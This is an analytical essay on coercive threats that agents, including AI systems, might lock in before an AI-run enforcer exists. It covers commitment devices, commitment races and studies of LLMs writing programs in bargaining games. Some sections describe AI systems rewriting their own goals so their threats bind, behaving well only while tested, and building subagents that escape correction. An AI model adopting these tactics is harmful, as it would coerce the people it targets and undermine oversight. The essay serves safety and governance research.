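# Threats and commitments locked in before a post-AI enforcer takes power

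## What it means to lock in a threat before an enforcer exists

Some writers on the transition to advanced AI predict or propose an enforcer, an authority powerful enough to apply rules to every other powerful agent, whether a state, a company or an AI system acting for one. AI systems might run the enforcer. It could ban coercive threats, but before it starts work, some agents may have made threats that they cannot easily take back. Almost nobody has written about what should happen to those threats. The nearest work covers related questions, such as why agents rush to bind themselves and how a new law should treat conduct that came before it.

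A threat here means a promise to harm someone unless they comply, where the threatener would gain nothing from the harm itself. That last condition separates a threat from a hard bargain. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the circumstances in which extortion works, distinguishes extortion from trade by comparing each with a "default option", roughly what an agent would do if it just pursued its own interests. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default, while extortion leaves the victim worse off than the default unless they hand something over. For example, a factory owner might offer, for a fee, not to drain a lake that people love. He is trading with them if he would profit from draining it, and threatening them if draining it would only cost him money.

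A commitment is a step that makes it hard or impossible for an agent to change a future action. A locked-in threat is one backed by such a commitment, so its maker can no longer easily withdraw it.

### A demands 40 from B

Take two agents, A and B. A demands 40 from B and threatens to destroy something that B values at 100. Carrying out the threat would cost A 10 and gain it nothing. Measured against a world in which A never made the threat, the possible outcomes are:

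| Outcome | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B pays | +40 | −40 |
| B refuses and A backs down | 0 | 0 |
| B refuses and A carries out the harm | −10 | −100 |

If A has not bound itself and B refuses, A would lose 10 by carrying out the threat and nothing by backing down, so A backs down. B can predict this, so it refuses. Now suppose that A has handed the means of destruction to a mechanism it cannot recall. B would lose 100 by refusing and 40 by paying, so it pays. A gains 40 from a threat that was previously worthless because it gave up the option to back down.

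B can do better by paying even if it isn't certain that A will carry out the harm. If B thinks A will do so with probability p, B loses an average of 100p by refusing, so paying is better when p is above 0.4. If B pays with probability q, A gains an average of 40q − 10(1 − q) by binding itself, which is positive when q is above 0.2. So A can have good reason to bind itself to a threat that B will probably refuse. At q = 0.3, A expects to gain 5 and B expects to lose 82, and there is a 70% chance that A carries out the harm and both lose.

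These sums leave out any loss from the act of binding. They also leave out the effect on onlookers, since, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, each side's choice is a signal to everyone watching. A threatener may scare off future trading partners, or may gain a useful reputation for ruthlessness. A victim who gives in invites the next demand, so the total loss from giving in can be well above 40.

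### Commitment, expectation, enforcement

The scenario has three stages, dated here for illustration. In year 1, A binds itself to a threat by setting up a mechanism that will destroy the thing B values unless 40 arrives by the end of year 6. In year 3, the major powers begin to negotiate over an enforcer, and agents start to expect a ban on threats. In year 5, the enforcer begins to operate and the ban takes effect. The window is the time between years 3 and 5, when agents know that a ban is coming and can still act freely. A's threat predates the window. Another agent, C, might bind itself in year 4 because it has learned of the negotiations, and the enforcer may have reason to treat C differently from A. The enforcer will also need a cut-off date to separate conduct the ban covers from conduct it does not, and this need not be the day enforcement starts.

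"Banning threats" can mean several things, because a threat consists of more than one act. A ban could target any of four moments:

- A binds itself. This happened in year 1, so by the time the enforcer exists the act is over.
- A keeps the binding in force. This goes on every day until A dismantles the mechanism or the mechanism fires, and it makes sense as an offence only if A still has some way to dismantle it.
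- A, or the mechanism on A's behalf, carries out the harm. With a deadline in year 6 this still lies ahead when enforcement starts, though there may be no decision left for A to make.
- A collects the payment. This may lie ahead too, unless B gave in during year 2, in which case the enforcer must decide whether A gets to keep the 40.

Existing law already targets both the threat and the payment. In many places threatening someone with violence is a crime whether or not the violence follows, and the doctrine of duress lets a person escape a contract made under pressure. The choice of target matters a good deal when the threat is already running. If the enforcer blocks the payment but leaves in place the mechanism that carries out the threat, B loses 100 instead of 40.

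A ban can deter threats that nobody has made yet by adding a penalty for carrying them out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats legal punishment as related to counterthreats and gives an example of how a counterthreat works. Alice has a button that would destroy $10,000 of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500. Bob then acquires a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press his button after Alice presses hers, pressing hers in effect costs her $2,500. Similarly, if A knows that carrying out the harm will bring a penalty of 150, the cost of doing so rises from 10 to 160, and binding itself is worthwhile only if B gives in with a probability above 0.8, up from 0.2 without the penalty. This assumes that A learns of the penalty before it binds itself, but in the scenario above A bound itself four years earlier.

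### Why anyone wants a ban

The main argument comes from *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They consider whether people with very different values could still reach a future close to the best possible one. They are most hopeful about trade, in which groups exchange what they care less about for what they care more about, and advanced AI makes the contracts reliable.

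Threats could spoil this. In the essay's example, Bob cares deeply about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he does not value. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would be without Alice. Trade, by contrast, is something both sides can regard as an improvement.

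How much executed threats matter depends on how much weight bad outcomes get relative to good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in a footnote to Forethought's *Better Futures*. Suppose that executed threats use up 1% of all resources. If good and bad weigh equally, even the worst threats lower the value of the future by only 2 percentage points, because the 1% produces a loss of one point where it could have produced a gain of one. If bad outcomes weigh 100 times as much, the same 1% outweighs everything good that the other 99% can produce, and the future is worse than nothing. Several moral views give bad outcomes extra weight. The extra weight could also have a practical cause, if some harms take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them.

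Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with better values may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to people without such scruples. The essay concludes that society should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifices.

This seems right, but Forethought says it has not looked into threats in much depth. It adds that little has been published on the subject, partly because people worry that spreading the ideas makes threats more likely. The running example is a threat to destroy something, so B can lose no more than the thing is worth, here 100. Forethought is more concerned about threats to create something terrible, which usually give the threatener more leverage for the same resources.

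The essay also says it is not obvious that a legal system which reliably prevented such threats would be "mutually agreeable and stable", a doubt that applies directly to any future ban. Another footnote attributes this doubt to the difficulty of drawing the line. Blackmail law typically considers whether the victim is harmed, and the bar is high. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money on the ground that he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. No legal system so far draws the line in a way that rules out value-destroying threats. Alice's threat against the animals might well be legal if the mistreatment itself were legal.

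Any definition must also account for the enforcer, because a ban backed by punishment fits the definition of a threat given above. It is a conditional promise to harm people unless they comply, made by an authority that gains nothing from the punishment. People treat the police differently from extortionists, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a practical explanation: most agents are better off in a world where harmful acts meet retaliation, but worse off in a world with extortion. According to the same essay, this does not draw a clean boundary between the two. A law that punishes people for failing to rescue a stranger technically extorts an egoist who would have walked past, yet most people have reason to support it. A threatener facing a ban has a strong incentive to exploit this ambiguity, for instance by claiming that it wanted to destroy the target anyway.

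Whether a ban would be "agreeable" depends on who expects to be threatened. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, agents on average have an interest in measures that make threats harder, because extortion destroys value overall. An agent that is confident it will only ever be the one making threats may not share this interest. In the running example, suppose two agents are equally likely to end up as A or B, and B pays with probability 0.3. Each then expects to lose 38.5, and should be willing to pay up to that much for a ban. An agent that already knows it will be A expects to gain 5, and would vote against the ban. (If B always paid, two agents who cared only about averages would have no use for a ban, because the 40 would just change hands.) Neither essay makes this point, but it follows that locked-in threats make a ban harder to agree on, because an agent that has locked in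 a threat already knows it will be the one threatening.

### Who would enforce it

The most concrete proposal for an AI-run enforcer appears in a short passage of Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) The essay is mainly about whether powers such as the United States and China should agree to divide future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise end up dominant. No higher authority can enforce such a deal between great powers, and one that became confident of taking nearly everything would have a strong reason to break it.

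One remedy in the essay is for the two powers to build a third party together, an "impartial military" strong enough to deter either of them from breaking the deal and controlled by AI systems bound to enforce the terms and otherwise keep order. Nothing like this has been possible before, because an enforcer strong enough to be credible is also the most valuable thing in the world to capture. The author hopes that jointly designed AI systems could have tamper-proof motives that both sides can easily check. The author is "fairly unsure" that such an important deal could really be enforced, though more hopeful than not, and adds that leaders may find the mechanisms too strange or untested to rely on.

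The proposed military would enforce one agreement between two parties. A general ban on threats would be a much larger job, and reading "otherwise keep order" to include one is an inference. The same essay suggests that each side could use AI systems to bind itself, for example to retaliate even when doing so no longer serves any purpose. An agent can do this alone, whereas a joint enforcer needs rivals to agree, build it and check each other's work. If both depend on similar technology, binding threats will probably become available first.

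An enforcer could also arise without an agreement. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its author describes as closer to work in progress, considers the case in which the first project to build AGI improves its systems so quickly that it gains overwhelming power over everyone else. The project might then be able to disarm every other military without bloodshed, making it a world government in practice. Whoever controlled it would decide whether to ban threats. The note also describes how other countries might prevent the project from gaining this power by credibly threatening to go to war, or to withhold essential parts for making chips, unless the leader shares its models. Some threats made before this kind of enforcer exists could therefore be intended to stop it from emerging.

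As of late November 2026, no such enforcer exists, and governments are not building one. The nearest steps are between Washington and Beijing. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a new dialogue in which the two governments expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models, and a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On the day of the meeting, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in Daily Sabah's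 *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

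## How a threat can be made binding

A gets its 40 only if its mechanism removes the option to back down, or makes backing down very damaging to A, and lets B see that it has done so. Many devices do one of these things much better than the other.

The fullest survey of such devices for AI systems is Leskelä's *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems. ("Multipolar" means that several powerful systems exist and none dominates.) Leskelä discusses these approaches:

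- Agents with transparent designs read each other's source code.
- Agents jointly build a far more capable arbitrator, which checks whether each of them means what it promises.
- Agents that trust each other for local reasons, such as shared components or a shared history, vouch for one another along a chain.
- An agent sets up a simple automatic device that responds to events in a predictable way.
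- An agent delegates the decision to another agent with different incentives.
- An agent relies on its reputation, or on other agents' power to punish it later.

Code reading, arbitrators and chains of trust are mainly ways to check a commitment, while automatic devices, delegation and reputation are ways to make one. Leskelä finds potentially serious drawbacks in all of them.

### An agent that rewrites itself

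An AI system could alter its own code so that it can't back down, or alter its goals so that it wants to carry out the threat. The change is hard to reverse because the system no longer wants to reverse it, but its developer, or anyone else who controls the computers it runs on, can still shut the system down or restore an earlier copy. Altered goals also make a ban on threats harder to apply. If A comes to want the destruction for its own sake, the harm no longer fits the definition of a threat, even though A gave itself that desire only to threaten B.

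B will struggle to check any of this. Modern AI systems are neural networks, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why one network cannot simply read another. A network can have billions of parameters, so a second network that took them all as input would have to be huge, and the first would then have to grow to read the second. Reordering a network's internal units also changes its list of parameters without changing its behaviour, so two systems with the same commitment could look completely different.

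Leskelä makes a similar point with a nematode worm, whose 302 neurons scientists have mapped but still mostly do not understand. One reader of the essay replied that nobody can run the map because it shows the wiring without the connection strengths, whereas an AI system could run a copy of another. A second reader suggested putting the copy in invented situations, such as one where it could betray its partner. This may be the most practical test, though a system that can tell a test from reality can pass by behaving well only during the test. Leskelä also warns that a perfectly readable agent may have changed its surroundings before it became readable, for example by building a second system that will later change the agent back.

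Researchers can already change how a language model responds to threats, though the best evidence comes from work meant to protect victims. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to make an agent respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to a threat to hurt its owner, so that threateners could target something harmless instead. They wrote 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with an equally severe threat to burn money, and measured whether the agent responded to both in the same way.

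Instructing the model worked badly. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better. So did outside code that had the model detect a money-burning threat, translate it into an ordinary threat, and respond to the translation without seeing the original. The outside code had the fewest side effects, but its use would be a problem for a threatener who wanted to bind itself, because whoever runs the code can quickly delete it. Fine-tuning is harder to remove, but it had strong unwanted effects on other behaviour in some of the tests, and it was only tried on GPT-3.5, now an old model.

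### A successor or subagent with fixed instructions

Instead of changing itself, A can build or appoint another agent, tell it to carry out the threat unless B meets A's demand, and give up the power to change its instructions. Economists call the general idea strategic delegation. For example, a manager who has to keep a firm in the market regardless of profits will react differently to a rival's threats than the firm's owners would.

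The arrangement is hard to reverse if A has destroyed its own credentials and the subagent controls its own money and computers. Otherwise A can change its mind, or a company hosting the subagent can turn it off.

If A builds a subagent to carry out its threat, B has as much trouble understanding the subagent as it had understanding A. Leskelä's partial solution is to train a new agent for this one job while observers watch the training. But carrying out a threat against a victim who resists takes general competence, and a generally competent subagent may be as hard to understand as A.

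Special hardware could help make a threat binding. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor. The seal is meant to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside, and the processor can prove to outsiders which code is running there. Security researchers have found ways around the seal, for instance by studying a program's timing and its pattern of memory use. Even with a valid proof, B learns only what is running now, and the owner can still cut the power.

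Fixed instructions also go wrong when circumstances change. Suppose B sends the 40 in year 5, but the bank returns it because the new ban forbids such payments. If the subagent only checks A's account, it won't find the payment and will carry out the harm.

### An automatic retaliation system

The best-known automatic threat is the Soviet "Dead Hand" of the Cold War, which its builders named Perimeter. It was meant to ensure retaliation for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union even if the attack killed everyone with the authority to order a response. Leskelä writes that sensor readings alone could "presumably" trigger it. In other accounts, leaders had to switch the system on during a crisis and a small crew in a bunker made the final decision, so someone could still have refused. The system fits the definition of a threat because a destroyed country gains nothing by destroying another, although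 many people would call it defence.

B can understand a sensor and a trigger more easily than it can understand a mind. Leskelä thinks such simple devices suit destructive threats especially well, because "destroy this unless that happens" needs little judgement, while an interesting trade agreement usually needs a lot. Armies do something similar when they mobilise troops that would be too costly to recall.

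Leskelä also describes a possible future in which early advanced AI systems are bad at proving their intentions and improve only after they redesign themselves to be readable. If that is right, the threats that agents lock in before an enforcer exists will mostly rely on crude devices.

Crude devices fail by going off when they shouldn't. According to Leskelä, something as minor as unusual weather has brought nuclear forces close to launching by mistake. Each step that removes A's chance to back down also removes a chance to catch an error.

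### Self-executing code on a blockchain

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. A program stored on it, called a smart contract, can hold money and pay it out under rules that its author cannot change unless the code allows it. B can read the code and see the money without trusting A.

Suppose A deposits 15 in a contract that destroys the deposit if A neither receives the 40 nor carries out the harm. If B refuses, A now loses 10 by carrying out the harm and 15 by backing down, so it carries out the harm. An enforcer can undo this binding with a large enough penalty. If it fines A 150 for carrying out the harm, A does better to back down and lose the 15. A fine would not stop a mechanism that carries out the harm without A, because A has no decision left to make.

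The contract also depends on someone to report whether the thing B values still exists, and that person can lie or give in to pressure. Anyone who kept a key for changing the code may be able to stop the contract, and so may the operators of the ledger, if enough of them agree to rewrite it. If nobody kept a key, nobody can fix a bug either, and the authorities may have no one to give orders to. In 2024, a US appeals court held that one sanctions law did not reach contracts that nobody can change.

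A reader of Leskelä's essay suggested that an agent could use a blockchain to commit itself to following the decisions of a particular neural network that others had already tested. Observers would then only need to know how the network behaves. But the network has to control something that matters, such as money on the blockchain, because otherwise the agent can publish one network and follow another.

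### Reputation

Some threateners have no commitment device, only a record of carrying out their threats. If A backs down once, later victims will be more likely to refuse. A will therefore accept a loss of 10 to carry out the harm if it expects its reputation to bring in more than 10 afterwards. This is the easiest kind of commitment to verify, since the record may be visible to everyone, but A can abandon the commitment at any moment.

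Reputation tends to be weakest when the stakes are highest. Leskelä points out that most agents will prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later, and that after a contest with high enough stakes there may be no future dealings in which reputation would matter. A reader replied that if honesty in small matters proved little, fewer agents would bother to fake it, and it would become better evidence again. Schlegel and Sun consider how forgetting could also weaken reputation, since an agent that could prove it had forgotten past offers could not sustain threats that depend on remembering them.

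In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games in which each player is tempted not to cooperate. Cooperation based on repeated play dropped sharply when the models kept meeting new partners and had to judge them by their past behaviour. Binding contracts and trusted mediators were the most effective ways to get cooperation. None of the games involved threats, so this is only slight evidence that a record of past behaviour alone would be a weak basis for threats between AI systems.

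An enforcer would affect threats based on reputation most. If the ban looks permanent, a reputation for carrying out threats has no future value, and A has no reason to spend 10 protecting it. Such threats may lapse without anyone dismantling them.

### When B cannot check

Suppose A has bound itself to carry out a threat, but B sees only the announcement, which A could have made without binding itself. If B thinks one in ten such announcements is backed by a real mechanism, it expects to lose an average of 10 by refusing and 40 by paying, so it refuses. The mechanism then carries out the threat and both lose, although B would have paid if it had known A was bound.

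Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a formal version of this problem. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. The program could be software, the weights of a neural network, a company's bylaws or a constitution. For instance, a program might cooperate only if it can prove that the other will cooperate, and two copies of that program cooperate with each other. But if the programs learn nothing about each other, the players are effectively back in the original game, where binding yourself does not influence the other side. In the team's simulations with fixed programs, cooperation rose as the programs learned more about each other.

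Leskelä calls it "unwise" to bind yourself to a threat without being able to show that you have, but it can happen. The Soviet Union told outsiders very little about Dead Hand. Some who have studied the system think it was partly meant to reassure Soviet leaders, who would have less reason to launch early on an uncertain warning if they trusted the system to retaliate. Other threateners may overestimate how convincing their proof is, or intend to reveal the mechanism later and never get the chance.

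The victim may also refuse to look at evidence that a threat is binding. People who want to trade have a reason to help check each other's promises, but a victim has little reason to help a threatener prove its threat. Leskelä notes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. An arbitrator that checks commitments could also refuse to certify threats.

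Before A binds itself, B benefits from a firm policy of ignoring proofs that A is bound, because A then gains nothing by doing so. Once A is bound, ignoring a genuine proof leaves B 60 worse off than paying. Unverifiable threats are also a problem for an enforcer, which cannot dismantle a mechanism it doesn't know about.

### Language models in program games

A bare promise does little to bind current models. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) finds that frontier models easily break public promises when it suits them. Program games let models make firmer commitments, and since 2025 researchers have run them with language models writing the programs.

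Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can read strategic code. They used 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The models had to predict from each strategy's code whether it would cooperate ten times in a row with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, predicting about 88% correctly, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. Models made more mistakes on strategies that involve chance.

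Suppose B could tell with 88% accuracy whether A's mechanism was binding, with the same error rate for binding and non-binding mechanisms. If one in ten announced threats were real, a mechanism that looked binding would be binding only about 45% of the time, barely above the 40% at which paying becomes worthwhile.

Agents running on the open model Kimi-K2 played ten matches per pairing, each lasting ten rounds. In each round, both agents wrote a Python program after seeing the other's previous program and the results so far. The two programs then played ten moves, with access to each other's current code. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game on a grid, in which a player loses two points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

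The programs inspected each other's code much less after the first round. The agents still responded to each other between rounds. A GPT-4o judge rated only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled near tit for tat, which copies the other side's last move. The agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

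So models can write programs that act on their behalf and understand other models' programs well enough to respond to them. This is much weaker evidence about whether they would lock in a threat. Each program bound its author for only ten moves, and the author could then rewrite it. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma also gains by defecting, whereas carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off. The agents shifted from reading code to judging by past behaviour, which suggests that when commitments expire quickly, agents rely mostly on each other's records.

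Lin and colleagues had o4-mini write the best reply to another player's fixed code, then swapped the roles and repeated the process. The programs quickly reached the best outcome in three simple coordination games, but results were unstable in a harder game about gathering food. The players in all these games shared the same interests, so none had a reason to make threats. But a system that always finds the best reply to a fixed program would be easy to extort, because it would give in to a threat whenever meeting the demand was better for it than suffering the harm.

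A party that reads another's commitment risks being manipulated by it. In *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, people describe their strategies in plain language and Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulates how each strategy would divide money with the others. A commenter predicted that the most successful entries would be texts that manipulate the model reading them. The reply was that a manual review rejects clear attempts. B would have no such reviewer when it inspected A's mechanism.

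### Release clauses

A release clause is a condition in a commitment that ends the commitment when it is met. For A's mechanism, it might read, "Stop permanently if, before the deadline, an authority begins to enforce a ban on threats by any major power, and two named inspectors confirm it."

Nobody seems to have worked out a release clause for threats, but Forethought discusses similar terms for voluntary agreements. Great powers could give a deal an expiry date, and private parties could agree on conditions that void it, with an AI arbitrator judging whether those conditions have been met. Both sides would choose that arbitrator, whereas a threatener would write its release clause alone, and the victim would have to decide whether to believe it.

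A has good reason to include a release clause. Suppose the enforcer starts work before the deadline, blocks B's payment and punishes A if the harm goes ahead. Carrying out the threat would then hurt both sides and benefit nobody, and a release clause would spare them that loss. The clause could also make other powers more willing to let A join the negotiations over the enforcer. It also gives A a way out if it bound itself too early, a mistake whose consequences the next section covers.

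The drawback for A is that B may decide to wait. Suppose B is 90% sure that the mechanism works and assigns probability r to the clause ending the threat before the deadline. B's expected loss from refusing is then 90(1 − r), which is less than 40 once r is above about 0.56. A can respond by moving the deadline to year 4, before the enforcer starts. The clause then hardly weakens the threat, but it also gives B no benefit.

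A clause that cancels the threat once an enforcer arrives can also be exploited. B, the target of the threat, could try to fake the enforcer's arrival or bribe the inspectors. A, who made the threat, could do the same if it wanted an excuse to back down, and B may suspect this and conclude that the threat is weaker than it looks. A could make the threat more convincing by demanding stronger proof that an enforcer has arrived, but this would also make the mechanism more likely to fire after a real enforcer arrives.

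## Why agents race to commit first

Agents who can bind themselves often face a game like Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and whoever swerves loses. Each driver would most like the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other can only swerve or crash, and so swerves. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Committing first can win the game, so agents have a reason to commit before they have thought things through.

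In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling asked which of two trucks full of dynamite will back up when they meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver would back up rather than block the road forever, and each knows this about the other, so nothing in the situation settles who reverses. Schelling argued that the advantage goes to whoever gives up the freedom to retreat. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with an outsider, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price now costs him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house.

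Schelling then imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If a buyer and seller each know what a house is worth to the other, the first to name a price with those words wins. But if they bargain by letter and a promise binds as soon as it is signed, the buyer may sign at $16,000 while the seller's letter, signed at $19,000, is still in the post. Both are then bound, and there is no sale. Schelling noticed that it can help to be out of reach here, because someone who is known not to receive messages can't be deterred by them.

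In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that as a graduate student he had the idea of binding oneself to gain an advantage in bargaining, and that he then saw it in practice throughout five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

### When both sides commit to too much

In 1982 Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's verbal argument into a mathematical model. In it, two bargainers each announce a demand, and each learns only afterwards how much it would lose by backing down. Neither sees how much the other would lose. An aggressive demand is therefore a gamble that backing down would mean a large loss for the bargainer making it and a small loss for the other. If both would lose a lot, neither backs down and the deal fails, even though both would have preferred almost any agreement.

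Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen simplified this in 2008 by letting each attempt at commitment succeed with a fixed probability *q*. Suppose two agents have 100 to divide and would split it evenly if neither were bound, but each can try to bind itself to taking everything. If both attempts succeed, neither agent gets anything. Both agents try, because an agent gets nothing anyway if the other's attempt succeeds, and trying can only help if the other's attempt fails. Both therefore succeed with probability *q*². At *q* = 0.8, the deal fails 64% of the time and each agent gets 18 on average, compared with 50 from an even split.

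Conflict can be easier to avoid when attempts to commit always succeed. If each attempt also slightly lowers the payoff of the agent making it, an agent that is sure the other will commit has no reason to try. There are therefore stable outcomes in which one side takes everything and the other gives in, though there is also one with a high probability of conflict. A small chance that attempts fail removes the reason to hold back. Miettinen and Perea, in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, note that conflict may be unavoidable in the 2008 model when agents can only try to commit before they negotiate and their attempts might fail. Both conditions are plausible for the devices that threateners could use.

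In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random. The two sides start with incompatible offers and wait until one side's commitment lapses, then agree. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the deal. A locked-in threat with no release clause never lapses, so the deadlock cannot end this way.

In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, the cost of conceding depends on what the players demand, and players who know each other well agree immediately. Agreement is harder in larger groups. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, found that when a deal needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains, and efficient equilibria exist only if commitments are reliable enough and the group is small enough. Great powers negotiating over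 an enforcer would probably need something close to unanimity, so this result is a bad sign for them.

In the laboratory, people who can commit first demand much less than theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs divided 12 euros. One player proposed a split, and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to rejecting anything below a chosen amount. A selfish responder should demand 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the same 2 euros as no deal, but most asked for about half or a little more. When both players could commit at the same time, they clustered even more tightly around an even split, and in late rounds they lost almost nothing to disagreement, while pairs who couldn't commit kept losing money to rejected offers.

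So the ability to commit can help people agree, at least when they share an idea of what is fair and that idea gives a clear answer, such as an even split of 12 euros. A fair division between two states, or between AI systems whose developers trained them on different principles, is much less clear. The players also stood to lose only a few euros, and they couldn't threaten each other with any harm beyond the loss of the deal.

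### "First" does not mean first by the clock

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, applied this reasoning to advanced AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, is concerned with agents he calls consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose purely on the basis of expected consequences and don't care how the options in front of them came about. The argument runs roughly as follows:

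1. Consequentialists are bullies. They will threaten someone whenever they expect the victim to give in and not retaliate.
2. They are also cowards. They give in to a credible threat if that is the cheapest option, even if the threatener created the situation on purpose. Concern for reputation can prevent this, but not when the stakes are high enough.
3. So a consequentialist that commits early can largely control what a later one does.
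4. Each therefore wants to commit before the others, and before it has learned as much as it would like.
5. Sometimes two of them commit in ignorance of each other, and the result is terrible for both.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, "first" refers to the order in which agents learn about each other. Suppose A plans to threaten B, but in January it runs a copy of B, finds that B will never give in, and drops the plan. B wins even though it doesn't formally adopt its policy until June, because A learned of the policy before making its own choice. If B had instead adopted the policy a year earlier but A had never heard of it, A would commit to the threat in January, and B would gain nothing from having committed earlier.

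Learning is dangerous in this race because an agent that studies its rivals may discover a commitment that it then has to accommodate. If its rivals can predict its thinking, it also can't bluff, and they may infer from its hesitation that it will give in. Kokotajlo accepts that agents also have a good reason to wait, since they will make better decisions once they know more. He claims only that the race pushes them to commit sooner than they otherwise would. They would all be better off if they all waited, but each does better by committing a little earlier than the rest.

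Defensive commitments can cause the same disaster. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each resolve to punish bullies severely, but they use different theories of fair bargaining. One uses the Nash solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose the AGIs, X and Y, are dividing 100 units and Y has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The most X could get is 100 and the most Y could get is 50, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives X about 67 and Y about 33. If X follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and Y follows Nash, their claims add up to about 117. Each sees the other as a bully and punishes it, though neither set out to threaten anyone.

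One objection is that humans fairly rarely get into costly fights or submit to threats. Kokotajlo replies that humans can't bind themselves for life at will, while an AI may only have to change its code. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against, and humans fight more where there is no authority over them. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he introduced his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held". The argument is strongest for agents that fit his narrow definition, and most of the dispute since then has been about whether powerful AI systems will fit it.

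### Two AIs that each demand 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs, here called X and Y, want the same resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it, and each needs time to verify what the other has done.

Suppose verification takes 30 days. X locks in a demand for 60% on day 0, and Y can't confirm this until day 30. If Y locks in its own demand for 60% on day 20, it does so without knowing about X's. Y learns on day 30 that the demands add up to 120%, and X learns this on day 50, but neither successor can back down. If verification had been instant, Y would have seen X's demand on day 0 and settled for the remaining 40%, which would be unfair to Y but would waste nothing.

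A clash is more likely the longer it takes each AI to see that the other has committed. Suppose each AI plans to lock in its demand on a random day in a 100-day period, and gives up the plan only if it sees that the other has already locked in its own. With a one-day delay, they clash about 2% of the time. With a ten-day delay they clash 19% of the time, and with a 30-day delay, 51%.

A sensible AI would weigh this risk. Suppose X and Y are dividing 100, each can lock in a demand for 60, a clash leaves both with nothing, and they split evenly if neither locks in. If X thinks there is a probability *p* that Y will lock in its demand unseen, X expects 60(1 − *p*) from locking in its own and 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*) from holding back. Locking in is better only if *p* is below 0.2, so a moderate demand isn't worth much risk. But if the demand is 90, locking in is better whenever *p* is below 0.8,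 because an AI that holds back and faces a demand for 90 keeps only 10. If each AI locks in just often enough to leave the other indifferent between locking in and holding back, they clash 4% of the time over demands of 60 and 64% of the time over demands of 90. These numbers are illustrative, but larger demands seem to make the race worse in two ways, by raising both the gain from going first and the loss from going second.

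X may prefer an unconditional commitment because Y could exploit a conditional one. Suppose X locks in a demand for 60% unless it verifies that Y has made an incompatible demand, in which case X will accept what is left. If both agents did this, no clash would be final. But as the Center on Long-Term Risk explains in a footnote, if Y sees that X will retreat from any incompatible demand, Y can safely demand 95%, leaving X with 5%.

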